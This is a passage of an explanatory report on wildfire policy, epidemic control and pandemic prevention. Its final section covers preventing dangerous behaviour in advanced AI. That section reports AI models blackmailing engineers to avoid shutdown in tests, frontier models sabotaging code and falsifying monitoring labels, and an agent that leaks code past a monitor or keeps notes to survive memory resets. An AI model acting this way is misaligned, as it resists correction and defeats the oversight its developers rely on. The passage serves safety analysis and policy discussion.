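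Supporters can point to 2025, when national forests had the most fires since 2016 but the burned area was little more than half the ten-year average, according to Schultz. The 2026 season was much worse. By late August, fires had burned millions of acres and seven people working on them had died, according to The Colorado Sun's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026). Although the country had been at its highest level of firefighting readiness since 18 July, some requests for crews and equipment went unanswered. Critics quoted in Mountain Journal's *Brave new world of wildland firefighting has changed under Trump administration* (2026) had argued that fighting every fire would require more resources than the government has.

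Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 fire season settles the argument over suppression. The Forest Service partly credited favourable weather for its 2025 success in the Pacific Northwest, and the hot, dry summer of 2026 would have been difficult under any policy. If Kreider and colleagues are right, suppression bias should already be making the fires that escape suppression more severe, but the effects of extra fuel will take decades to appear.

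Meanwhile, the Forest Service has done less to reduce fuel. The area it treated fell from about 4.1 million acres in 2024 to 2.6 million in 2025, and controlled burning fell by nearly 44 per cent, according to NationofChange's *Wildfire mitigation work drops by 35% in 2025* (2026). Schultz gives a higher total of 3.3 million acres for 2025. Differences in what counts as treatment may explain part of the gap. The Forest Service and Department of the Interior's *Summary of Federal Wildland Fire Fuels Management Accomplishments* includes some wildfires in its totals. These made up about 19 per cent of the acres treated in 2003, and an agency that puts out every fire as fast as it can will have fewer of them to count.

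Congress and the administration have both tried to make fuel work easier:

- The Fix Our Forests Act would expand forest management and prescribed burning. It had White House backing by August, according to FireRescue1's *Bipartisan wildfire bill gains momentum with White House backing* (2026).
- In September the Senate unanimously passed a bill to stop air-quality rules from penalising states for prescribed burns. The House had passed a competing version in April, as Roll Call's *Wildfire bill to ease path for controlled burns passes Senate* (2026) explains. Most House Democrats opposed it because it would also excuse pollution linked to droughts and heat waves.
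- The Forest Service proposed ending restrictions on road building and logging in nearly 45 million acres of national forest, according to Merino (2026), in *Trump moves to end protections for nearly 45M acres of national forests*. Roads would help crews reach fires and thin trees, but they would also bring in more people who might start fires.

On 10 November the White House's *Presidential Determination Concerning Wildfire Suppression Activities in the United States* (2026) also removed a legal obstacle to federal firefighting, including retardant drops, by exempting it from most water-pollution rules for a year.

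Staff shortages may limit prevention more than the law does. The Forest Service partly blamed the decline in fuel treatment on staff leaving to fight fires, according to NationofChange. Losing staff from other jobs can also reduce firefighting capacity. Many rangers and timber technicians hold "red cards", which qualify them to help on large fires, and KRPS's *As western fires erupt, Trump's Forest Service says it's now fully staffed* (2026) reports that an unknown number of them were among the permanent staff who recently lost their jobs. An agency could protect some prevention work by employing burn crews whom dispatchers can't send to wildfires, but it would then have fewer firefighters available in a summer like 2026.

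## Epidemics from animal spillover to outbreak control

Health services can end some epidemics by finding and isolating people who are ill. This worked against SARS in 2003 but not against COVID-19, although closely related viruses cause the two diseases. The main reason is that people with SARS rarely infected anyone until they were clearly ill.

### When isolation is enough

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, use two numbers to judge whether isolation can stop an outbreak:

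- **R**, the reproduction number, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. An outbreak grows if R is above 1.
- **θ** (theta) is the share of those infections that happen before the infected person has symptoms, or that come from people who never have any.

Suppose R is 3 and θ is 10 per cent. Each patient infects an average of 0.3 people before falling ill and 2.7 afterwards. If everyone with symptoms goes into perfect isolation at once, only the 0.3 remain, so ten patients infect three people, who infect about one, and the outbreak dies out. Perfect isolation can stop an outbreak only if

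R × θ < 1

Real isolation is imperfect. If it prevents a share ε of the infections that would happen after symptoms begin, each patient infects an average of

Rθ + (1 − ε) × R(1 − θ)

The table applies this to four diseases. The figures for SARS and smallpox, and θ for influenza, lie within the ranges Fraser and colleagues took from earlier studies. For influenza, they could only say that R was below 21, based on an outbreak at a boys' boarding school. The table therefore uses 2, which is closer to later estimates for past pandemics. The COVID-19 figures are for the original virus. Michael Johansson and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2021 that people without symptoms caused 59 per cent of infections.

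| Disease | R | θ | People each patient infects with perfect isolation | With 90% effective isolation | With 75% effective isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3 | 10% | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Smallpox | 6 | 10% | 0.6 | 1.14 | 1.95 |
| Pandemic influenza | 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| COVID-19 | 3 | 60% | 1.8 | 1.92 | 2.1 |

SARS and COVID-19 have the same R in the table, so they differ only in θ. Health services could fail to prevent a quarter of the infections caused by people with SARS symptoms and still just about stop the outbreak. With COVID-19, even perfect isolation of people with symptoms would leave each patient infecting 1.8 others.

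It is less certain that isolation alone would control smallpox. If R were 10 and θ were 20 per cent, the highest values in the range, each patient would still infect two people even with perfect isolation. Health workers would also have to trace each patient's contacts and quarantine them before they became infectious. Fraser and colleagues predicted that isolation and tracing together would control smallpox even at the highest plausible R, although they assumed that tracers reached every contact immediately.

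Influenza is harder to control in practice than in the table, which is based on people isolating the moment they feel ill. Somebody who falls ill at work may stay until the end of the day. Fraser and colleagues count infections during such delays as part of θ. If delays raised θ from 40 to 60 per cent, each patient would infect 1.2 people even if isolation were otherwise perfect. Tracers would also have very little time to find anyone, because symptoms start only about two days after infection.

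A slow disease can be just as hard to control. HIV takes years to cause serious illness, and more than 80 per cent of transmission happens before then. Fraser and colleagues concluded that isolating people with symptoms and tracing their contacts would have done little to stop its early spread.

### How SARS ended

SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002. Travellers carried it to more than two dozen countries, and it infected about 8,100 people and killed about 800. Patients shed the most virus five to ten days after they fell ill, which gave hospitals several days to isolate them. In Hong Kong, patients at first took too long to reach hospital, but they went sooner after public announcements urged people to seek care early. By July 2003, health services had broken every known chain of transmission.

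A small number of patients caused a large proportion of SARS cases. Isolating those patients early would have prevented many infections, but missing just one could restart an outbreak.

People with COVID-19 were most infectious around the time their symptoms began, and many never noticed they were ill. A few places, including New Zealand and Taiwan, still kept the virus under control for long periods. They closed their borders and quarantined arrivals whether or not they had symptoms, and New Zealand also ordered everyone to stay at home for several weeks. These measures don't require knowing who is infected, so they can work even when much of the transmission occurs before or without symptoms (a high θ), but they cost far more than isolating the sick.

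### The cost of delay

Epidemics are cascading risks, so delays make them harder to control. Suppose cases double every 3 days and a tracing team can handle 500. Starting from one case, nine doublings produce 512, so the team is overwhelmed about 27 days after the first infection. Doubling the size of the team delays this by only 3 days, while discovering the outbreak on day 9 instead of day 18 gives the team 9 more days to work. Once the team falls behind, untraced patients infect more people and the epidemic may grow faster.

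Fraser and colleagues give a rough formula for the doubling time, 0.69 × T ÷ (R − 1), where R is the average number of people each case infects and T is the average time between one person's infection and the infections they cause. If T is 6 days and R is 2.5, cases double every 2.8 days. If people reduce their contacts until R falls to 1.5, cases double every 8.3 days, and an outbreak takes about 75 days instead of 25 to grow from one case to 500. Measures too weak to end an epidemic can still give health services about seven more weeks to prepare.

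In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021), Edward Knock and colleagues estimated the harm caused by delaying England's first national lockdown, which began in late March 2020. They fitted a model to regional data and simulated different start dates.

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
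| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

Delaying lockdown by another week would have caused over three times as many deaths as locking down a week earlier would have prevented. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* also estimates that an earlier lockdown would have saved about 23,000 lives, and adds that even earlier restrictions might have made a mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a simpler method and estimates that locking down a week earlier would have saved 34,000 lives and reduced the time needed in full lockdown from 69 to 35 days.

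These estimates depend on people obeying an earlier order about as well as they obeyed the real one. Knock and colleagues also warn that a smaller first wave could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had brought its autumn restrictions forward too.

### Ring vaccination against smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and it is the only human disease that people have eradicated. Early campaigns aimed to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population, but the virus could still spread in crowded places that reached this target. In late 1966 an American doctor, William Foege, faced an outbreak in eastern Nigeria with too little vaccine for everyone. Foege's team asked missionaries to report cases by radio, then vaccinated the people around each one. The method, now called ring vaccination, has four steps:

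1. Find a patient and isolate them.
2. Trace and vaccinate everyone the patient may have infected.
3. Vaccinate the people around those contacts.
4. Watch the whole group, and start again around any new case.

The World Health Organization (WHO) used this approach in its smallpox eradication programme, often searching house to house for patients. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The programme cost about $300 million, and the WHO estimates that the world has saved more than $1 billion a year since.

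Smallpox suited the method unusually well:

- **Patients were easy to find.** They had a distinctive rash and seldom infected anyone before it appeared.
- **Vaccinators could overtake the virus.** Symptoms began about 12 days after infection, and a vaccine given in the first few days could still prevent the disease or make it milder.
- **The vaccine was practical.** It withstood heat, and one dose protected people for years.
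- **Animals did not carry the virus.** Once people stopped infecting one another, it had no other natural source.

Ring vaccination, which means vaccinating the contacts of infected people, has worked against Ebola, which mostly spreads after people fall ill. In a 2015 trial in Guinea, none of the contacts who were vaccinated right away developed Ebola ten or more days later. But some animals carry Ebola viruses, so ending an outbreak doesn't prevent the next spillover. Ring vaccination could not have stopped COVID-19 in early 2020, because no vaccine existed and many infected people had no symptoms.

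### Preventing spillover

Some measures try to stop animal viruses from reaching people. Wildlife markets and farms keep many species close together, and infection can spread further at each stage between the hunter and the buyer. In *Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention*, Dobson, Pimm and colleagues (2020) recommend keeping primates, bats, pangolins, civets and rodents out of markets. They would still allow safer hunting by remote communities that need wild meat for protein. In February 2020 China permanently banned eating most wild land animals but still allows trade for fur, medicine, pets and research.

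Clearing forest brings people and livestock into contact with wild animals along its edges. Suppose people clear square plots at random until a share p of the forest is gone. The chance that any two neighbouring plots form an edge is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when half the forest is gone. Clearing the first quarter of the forest creates three-quarters of the maximum edge. Protecting intact forest therefore prevents more new edge than protecting the last fragments. Contact may decline as people clear the second half, but Dobson and colleagues expect any outbreak at that stage to be larger because more people and livestock live nearby.

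Governments can slow deforestation. Brazil cut Amazon deforestation by 70 per cent between 2005 and 2012 while soy production continued to rise, although deforestation later increased again. These figures do not measure how many outbreaks the reduction prevented.

Farms can pass viruses from wild animals to people. Nipah virus emerged in Malaysia in 1998 on a pig farm surrounded by mango trees at the edge of a forest. Bats infected the pigs, which then infected people. Separating fruit trees from pigs is a cheap precaution. In Bangladesh, bats contaminate the palm sap that people drink, and collectors can protect it with bamboo skirts. *The infectious disease trap of animal agriculture* argues that governments should also address the growing demand for meat and other animal products, because monitoring and culling usually start only after a dangerous virus has appeared.

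Laboratories need their own precautions. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. Health workers vaccinated and quarantined her contacts, of whom only her mother fell ill. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS from improperly inactivated virus. Nine people fell ill and one died before isolation and quarantine ended the outbreak. Better ventilation and training reduce such risks, but using a harmless strain removes the hazard. Kletz recommended the same kind of substitution for hazardous chemicals.

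The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Many virologists favour an animal source, but a laboratory accident remains possible. The two main cost estimates for preventing pandemics cover only natural spillover and include no money for laboratory safety.

### What prevention would cost

Dobson and colleagues estimated the annual cost of a worldwide programme:

| Measure | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Ending the wild meat trade in China | $19.4 billion |
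| Halving deforestation | $1.5–9.6 billion |
| Reducing spillover from livestock | $480–850 million |
| Monitoring the wildlife trade | $250–750 million |
| Detecting and controlling early outbreaks | $220–280 million |
| Other spillover programmes, mainly the search for unknown viruses | $120–340 million |
| **Total** | **$22–31 billion** |

In their main calculation, Dobson and colleagues assumed that a pandemic like COVID-19 has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year and would cost $11.5 trillion, so the expected loss is $115 billion a year. A programme costing $30.7 billion a year would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a pandemic by about 27 per cent. Under other assumptions, the break-even reduction ranged from 12 to 76 per cent. They did not estimate how large a reduction the programme would achieve.

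About half of the $11.5 trillion was lost economic output. The rest was the value of about 590,000 deaths, the number forecast by late July 2020, at $10 million each. That death count makes the total too low, since the WHO later estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. However, $10 million per life is a figure for rich countries, and applying it worldwide inflates the total.

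Ending China's wildlife trade accounts for $19.4 billion, most of the programme's cost. This is close to the annual output of the country's wildlife farms, whose workers and land can move to other uses, so it probably overstates the lasting loss. Without this measure, the programme would cost $2.6 to $11.8 billion. The remaining measures in the $30.7 billion programme would break even if they reduced the risk by about 10 per cent.

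In *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022) listed new animal viruses that had killed at least 10 people since 1918, scaled the deaths to today's population and estimated an average of 3.3 million deaths a year. Valuing each life at $107,000, the lowest figure they considered, gives an annual loss of about $350 billion. They put the cost of prevention at around $20 billion a year, or about 6% of that loss.

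The average depends heavily on the 1918 influenza pandemic. Without it, Bernstein and colleagues' estimate falls to 0.4 million deaths a year, or $40 billion at the same value per life. Counting lives alone, prevention would then have to reduce the risk by about half to break even, instead of about 6 per cent. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* objects that the 1918 pandemic happened before antibiotics, which could have saved many patients with bacterial pneumonia. The list also contains no outbreaks between 1918 and 1951, so part of the apparent increase since then may reflect better detection. But a pandemic that happens once a century shouldn't be left out merely because it dominates the average.

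Bernstein and colleagues say that even a 1 per cent reduction in risk would justify the $20 billion cost. This is true only if each life is valued at much more than $107,000. At $107,000 per life, such a reduction would save about $3.5 billion in lives and $2 billion in economic output each year, far less than the cost.

Both groups include virus discovery in their programmes, based on the budget of the Global Virome Project, which aimed to find 70 per cent of the unknown wildlife viruses that might infect people. Peter Daszak, a co-author of both papers, was on that project's board. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that a virus's genome does not readily show which species it can infect or how dangerous it is, so officials may not be able to use a catalogue to decide where to act.

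Early detection looks like a better measure to fund first. In Bangladesh, a hospital project costing $200,000 a year tripled the number of Nipah spillovers that researchers found. Dobson and colleagues count early detection as prevention because it can stop a pandemic, but in a bow-tie analysis it is a response to the first human infection.

### Fast vaccines

Governments cannot prevent every spillover, and a vaccine can help wherever a virus came from. In 2021, Britain proposed the 100 Days Mission to the G7 group of rich democracies. The goal is to have safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine was approved about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

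In 2024, Gregory Barnsley and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated from a model that having COVID-19 vaccines ready in 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths, or 11 million with more investment in manufacturing and health systems. COVID-19 was a favourable case, however, because scientists had already worked on vaccines against related viruses. HIV still has no vaccine after more than 40 years of research.

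Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. If cases kept doubling every 3 days, a single infection would lead to 8.6 billion by day 99, more than the world's population. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but the calculation shows why fast vaccines can't replace early containment.

Supporters of spillover prevention argue that governments have concentrated too much on response. In 2023 *Prevention of zoonotic spillover* criticised the World Bank's Pandemic Fund and the draft pandemic treaty for focusing on detection and reaction. Bernstein and colleagues add that a vaccine usually works against one disease, while protecting a forest can reduce the risk from many viruses and store carbon. Dobson and colleagues value that carbon benefit at about $4 billion a year.

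The case for stopping spillover is strongest for viruses with a high R × θ, because a response may fail before a vaccine is ready, but nobody knows in advance which animal viruses those will be. Surveillance and vaccine research have better evidence, since researchers can count the outbreaks that surveillance detects and measure how well a vaccine works. No comparable study shows how many pandemics a wildlife ban or a protected forest prevents. A sensible budget would therefore fund early detection first, along with inexpensive precautions on farms and in laboratories. Forest protection is easier to justify where it also has other benefits.

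Funding for either approach can disappear quickly. *Interventions to Reduce Risk for Pathogen Spillover and Early Disease Spread* warned in 2023 that programmes run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) depended on government priorities. The US government closed the agency in July 2025 and a month later announced nearly $500 million in cuts to mRNA vaccine development. Some of the first approved COVID-19 vaccines were mRNA vaccines.

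### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty designed to be legally binding, on 20 May 2025. It covers both prevention and response, but its provisions on response are more specific. Countries would plan to reduce spillover, improve laboratory safety and coordinate work on human, animal and environmental health, as far as their laws and resources allow. The agreement sets no targets for deforestation or the wildlife trade. Most of the other practical articles concern preparedness and response, including health services, research, manufacturing and the distribution of medical supplies.

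The most contested part of the WHO Pandemic Agreement is a system for sharing dangerous viruses and the products that companies make from them. Scientists need samples and genetic sequences quickly to design vaccines, and the countries that provide them want a fair share of the results. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to offer the WHO 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests as they produce them, with at least half of that share free of charge. Countries have not yet agreed on the annex that will set out the details.

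On 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly, which brings together the WHO's member states, gave negotiators another year to work on the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The European Union and a group of African countries have proposed different systems. Both would use legally binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, but they differ on where to keep samples and data and when recipients would have to share benefits. In September negotiators were still discussing which viruses count as having pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

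After two weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access to viruses and sharing the benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for presenting the Pandemic Agreement's annex on these issues to the World Health Assembly. Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before its prevention measures and rules for sharing vaccines become binding.

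## Preventing dangerous behaviour in advanced AI

AI developers can act at several points to keep a system within the limits they set. They can delay building it, train it to behave well, test it before relying on it, and keep copies away from people who would misuse it.

### Not building, or waiting

A company that never builds a dangerous AI system needs no barriers against it. The same idea underlies inherently safer design in chemical plants. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, want to stop training more powerful models entirely. The companies' leaders have asked for limits instead.

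In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The frontier means the most capable models at any given time. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that no company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter urging the companies to coordinate (New York State Assembly, 2026).

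Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose its benefits. Amodei instead outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts:

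- **Risk assessments** whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
- **Testing and audits** by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block training or release.
- **Embedded evaluators** who work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- **A waiting period** before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
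- **Capability thresholds** that a company may not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic CEO Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one and progress accelerates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

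To illustrate what a wait could achieve, suppose the next model would take 360 days to build at today's speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research. During the wait, researchers continue to use the previous model.

| Time to build | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First successor | 180 days | 187 days | 225 days |
| Second successor | 90 days | 97 days | 135 days |
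| Third successor | 45 days | 52 days | 90 days |
| All three | 315 days | 336 days | 450 days |

Each wait adds only half its length, because research continues at half speed. The fourth successor would take 45 days even with only the older model's help, so the company would finish it before the 90-day wait ended. A fixed wait therefore slows the acceleration but does not end it. In practice, chip shortages and long experiments would also slow later models, but if progress became that fast, Amodei's capability thresholds would probably matter more than the wait.

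Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which staff can use the new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. However, a rule that exempts safety work is hard to enforce because a better method for training a well-behaved model may also produce a more capable one.

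A company that waits alone also loses ground. According to Parekh, Amodei considers six weeks a long time when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Jones described this prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for the companies' position. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after a security breach in July that companies may have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

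### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Testing and audits have fixed costs, which a big company with one family of models can afford. Sacks argues testing and audits would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build, but Amodei's plan would exempt most of these because it applies only near the frontier. His objection applies more strongly to newcomers trying to catch up with the leaders.

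In September, Sacks said that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability lets companies choose their own precautions and makes them pay if they choose badly. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and money can't compensate for some losses.

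Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slower one. This is an argument against relying on companies to wait voluntarily, and Amodei agrees that only a law can bind every company.

OpenAI's leaders published their own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. Altman and Greg Brockman propose evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. In a commentary on the plan, Downes (2026) calls this proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, but an evolving limit restrains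 a company only if somebody else decides when to raise it.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round survey from early 2025 in which 24 American specialists assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. They found incentives to discover and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what ranked lowest. The specialists also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

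Amodei is therefore asking for some of the measures that the experts rated lowest. The experts judged feasibility before companies began asking for binding rules and before several states passed AI safety laws, so their judgements may be out of date. Congress had still not passed such a law by early December 2026. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum requirements and let states go further in most areas.

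### Alignment training

A company that builds a capable model can still train it not to misuse its abilities. Anthropic began studying this closely after models from several companies behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) then compared ways of training Anthropic's Claude models to behave better.

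The most direct method was to train a model on staged situations like those in the test. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that this reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent when the training examples showed good behaviour without ethical reasoning, and to 3 per cent when the same examples included the reasoning.

The researchers also trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. These examples were less like the test, since the user made the decision and the model only advised. Even so, 3 million tokens of advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. In another experiment, they used fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. This reduced misbehaviour by more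 than a factor of three.

A good test score can be falsely reassuring if the training resembles the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on staged cases, but *Teaching Claude Why* reports that in situations very different from those cases, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Bengio and colleagues describe a coin experiment in which an agent had the same problem.

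Training on advice also did better on a broader assessment, which suggests that it taught the model something more general. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because one method can generalise better than another and still fail in many untested situations.

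Newer models still misbehave in some tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. These cases show that developers can't yet rely on alignment training alone to prevent such behaviour, though four case studies can't establish how often it occurs.

### Tests and safety cases

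Companies test models before using them for important work. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), all the frontier companies had published safety frameworks by September 2025. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold above which extra protection is required. If a model reaches that threshold, the company must add the safeguards listed in the framework before going ahead.

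A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that an AI agent can't send the company's secret code to outsiders. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the agent can reach only approved websites and that a monitor catches attempts to hide code in ordinary messages. One team would then train a substitute model to attack the safeguards, and the developer would use the results as evidence.

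It also matters when the company asks for this evidence, because a test before public release comes too late if a model has already spent months writing the company's own software. In November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Amodei's proposed risk assessments would start even earlier, when training begins.

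Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, so a passed test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

Even perfectly realistic tests can't easily rule out rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The model could still fail almost 1,000 times a day if it performs a million tasks in that time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to represent the tasks people give the model.

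In June 2026 Amodei proposed that governments require technical testing of frontier models, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. But aircraft inspectors have agreed methods and decades of accident records, which AI testers lack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a framework OpenAI published shortly before, which gave much more detail on how federal law should override state law than on how to measure a model's abilities, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessments. Under a licensing law without those details, a licence would mostly confirm that a company had completed its own tests.

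### Keeping dangerous models from others

A careful developer's training and testing do not restrain someone who steals the model or builds a similar one. The thief can run the weights without the original safeguards and train the model further to remove its tendency to avoid causing harm. Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models to restricted groups of computers, according to Parekh. Stolen weights, unlike stolen chemicals, can be copied any number of times, so a single theft may permanently defeat this barrier.

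Researchers at Anthropic have also studied how to isolate knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses in separate parts of a model, which the developer can switch on or off. A company might leave the part about dangerous viruses out of the version it gives most customers and include it only for approved laboratories. If the separation withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge, this would come closer to removing the hazard than training a model to refuse questions.

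Rivals can also reproduce a capability without stealing anything, and this gets cheaper as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models how each company, government or criminal group compares what a capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. In this model, as the cost falls, more of them find it worthwhile. Enforcement gets harder even if the law never changes, because officials have more actors to watch or stop.

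Export controls on chips and rules on access to cloud computing delay the spread of a capability by raising the cost of acquiring it. If that cost starts at $100 million and falls by two-thirds every year, a group that can spend $1 million will be able to afford the capability after about 4.2 years. A control that triples the cost delays this by one year, and one that multiplies it by nine delays it by two. If the cost fell by nine-tenths a year instead, tripling it would cause a delay of less than six months.

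Controls work best on groups that can only just afford the capability. A rich government might pay three times the price, and a group with almost no money would have to wait anyway. Sytsma recommends using the delay to protect the later steps between a capability and the harm it could cause. For example, someone who learns from an AI model how to make a virus still needs materials and equipment, which governments may be able to control long after the model has become cheap.

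Laws that cover only frontier AI models can stop applying to a model that is still dangerous, because a model that was among the most capable in the world can become an ordinary one within a few years and keep its dangerous abilities. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates worry about smaller models partly because people can download them and remove most of their guardrails. A law would still cover a former frontier model if its threshold were based on what the model can do rather than how it ranks against others.

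### Borrowing hazard analysis from industry

All these measures depend on developers thinking of the right dangers. Mylius found that company frameworks mentioned workshops, discussions with experts and forecasting, but described no systematic way to find hazards. Mylius applied Nancy Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company.

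The agent can read and write the company's code and visit websites, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius chose the theft of company secrets as the loss to avoid and examined the software, other AI models and people that could control the agent. The resulting list of dangers includes these:

- Staff shut the agent down too late after it tries to send code outside.
- The software that should clear the agent's memory between tasks fails to clear it.
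- A human auditor reports a malicious piece of work as trustworthy.
- The agent stores notes in the company's files and reads them after a memory reset.

In the last case, every component can work as designed, as probably happened with the Mars Polar Lander. The reset clears the memory and the file system stores files, but together they let the agent continue a plan that the reset should have ended. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA on the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and Google would probably have had at least four fewer major incidents if it had known about them from the start. There is no comparable measurement for AI safety.

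A fault tree works backwards from the accident. The analyst writes the accident, called the top event, at the top and asks what would have to happen immediately before it. Causes that must all occur meet at an "and" gate, where the analyst multiplies their probabilities if the causes are independent. Causes that are each enough on their own meet at an "or" gate, where the analyst can add their probabilities if they are small.

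Suppose an AI agent leaks secret code only if it tries to, finds a way out and evades a monitor. It tries in 1 task in 10,000. It can get out through a badly configured network or a software flaw, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so its chance of finding a way out is about 1 in 50. The monitor misses 1 attempt in 10. A fault tree combining these probabilities predicts about one leak in 5 million tasks, or one every five days for a company whose agents do a million tasks a day.

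The diagram is useful even when the numbers are guesses, because it shows which barriers all the routes have to pass. The numbers are much harder to defend than those for a chemical plant. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails from records of many similar pumps, but each new AI model may behave differently from the last. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, identify several other problems:

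- **There is no blueprint.** Developers can't derive a model's behaviour from a design.
- **Laboratory results may not transfer.** A model can behave differently with real users, in other environments or among other AI systems.
- **Ability is only one part of risk.** A score for hacking skill doesn't show who would use the model, against which target, or how much damage would follow.
- **Failures may be linked.** Published estimates tend to neglect how one event changes the probability of the next.

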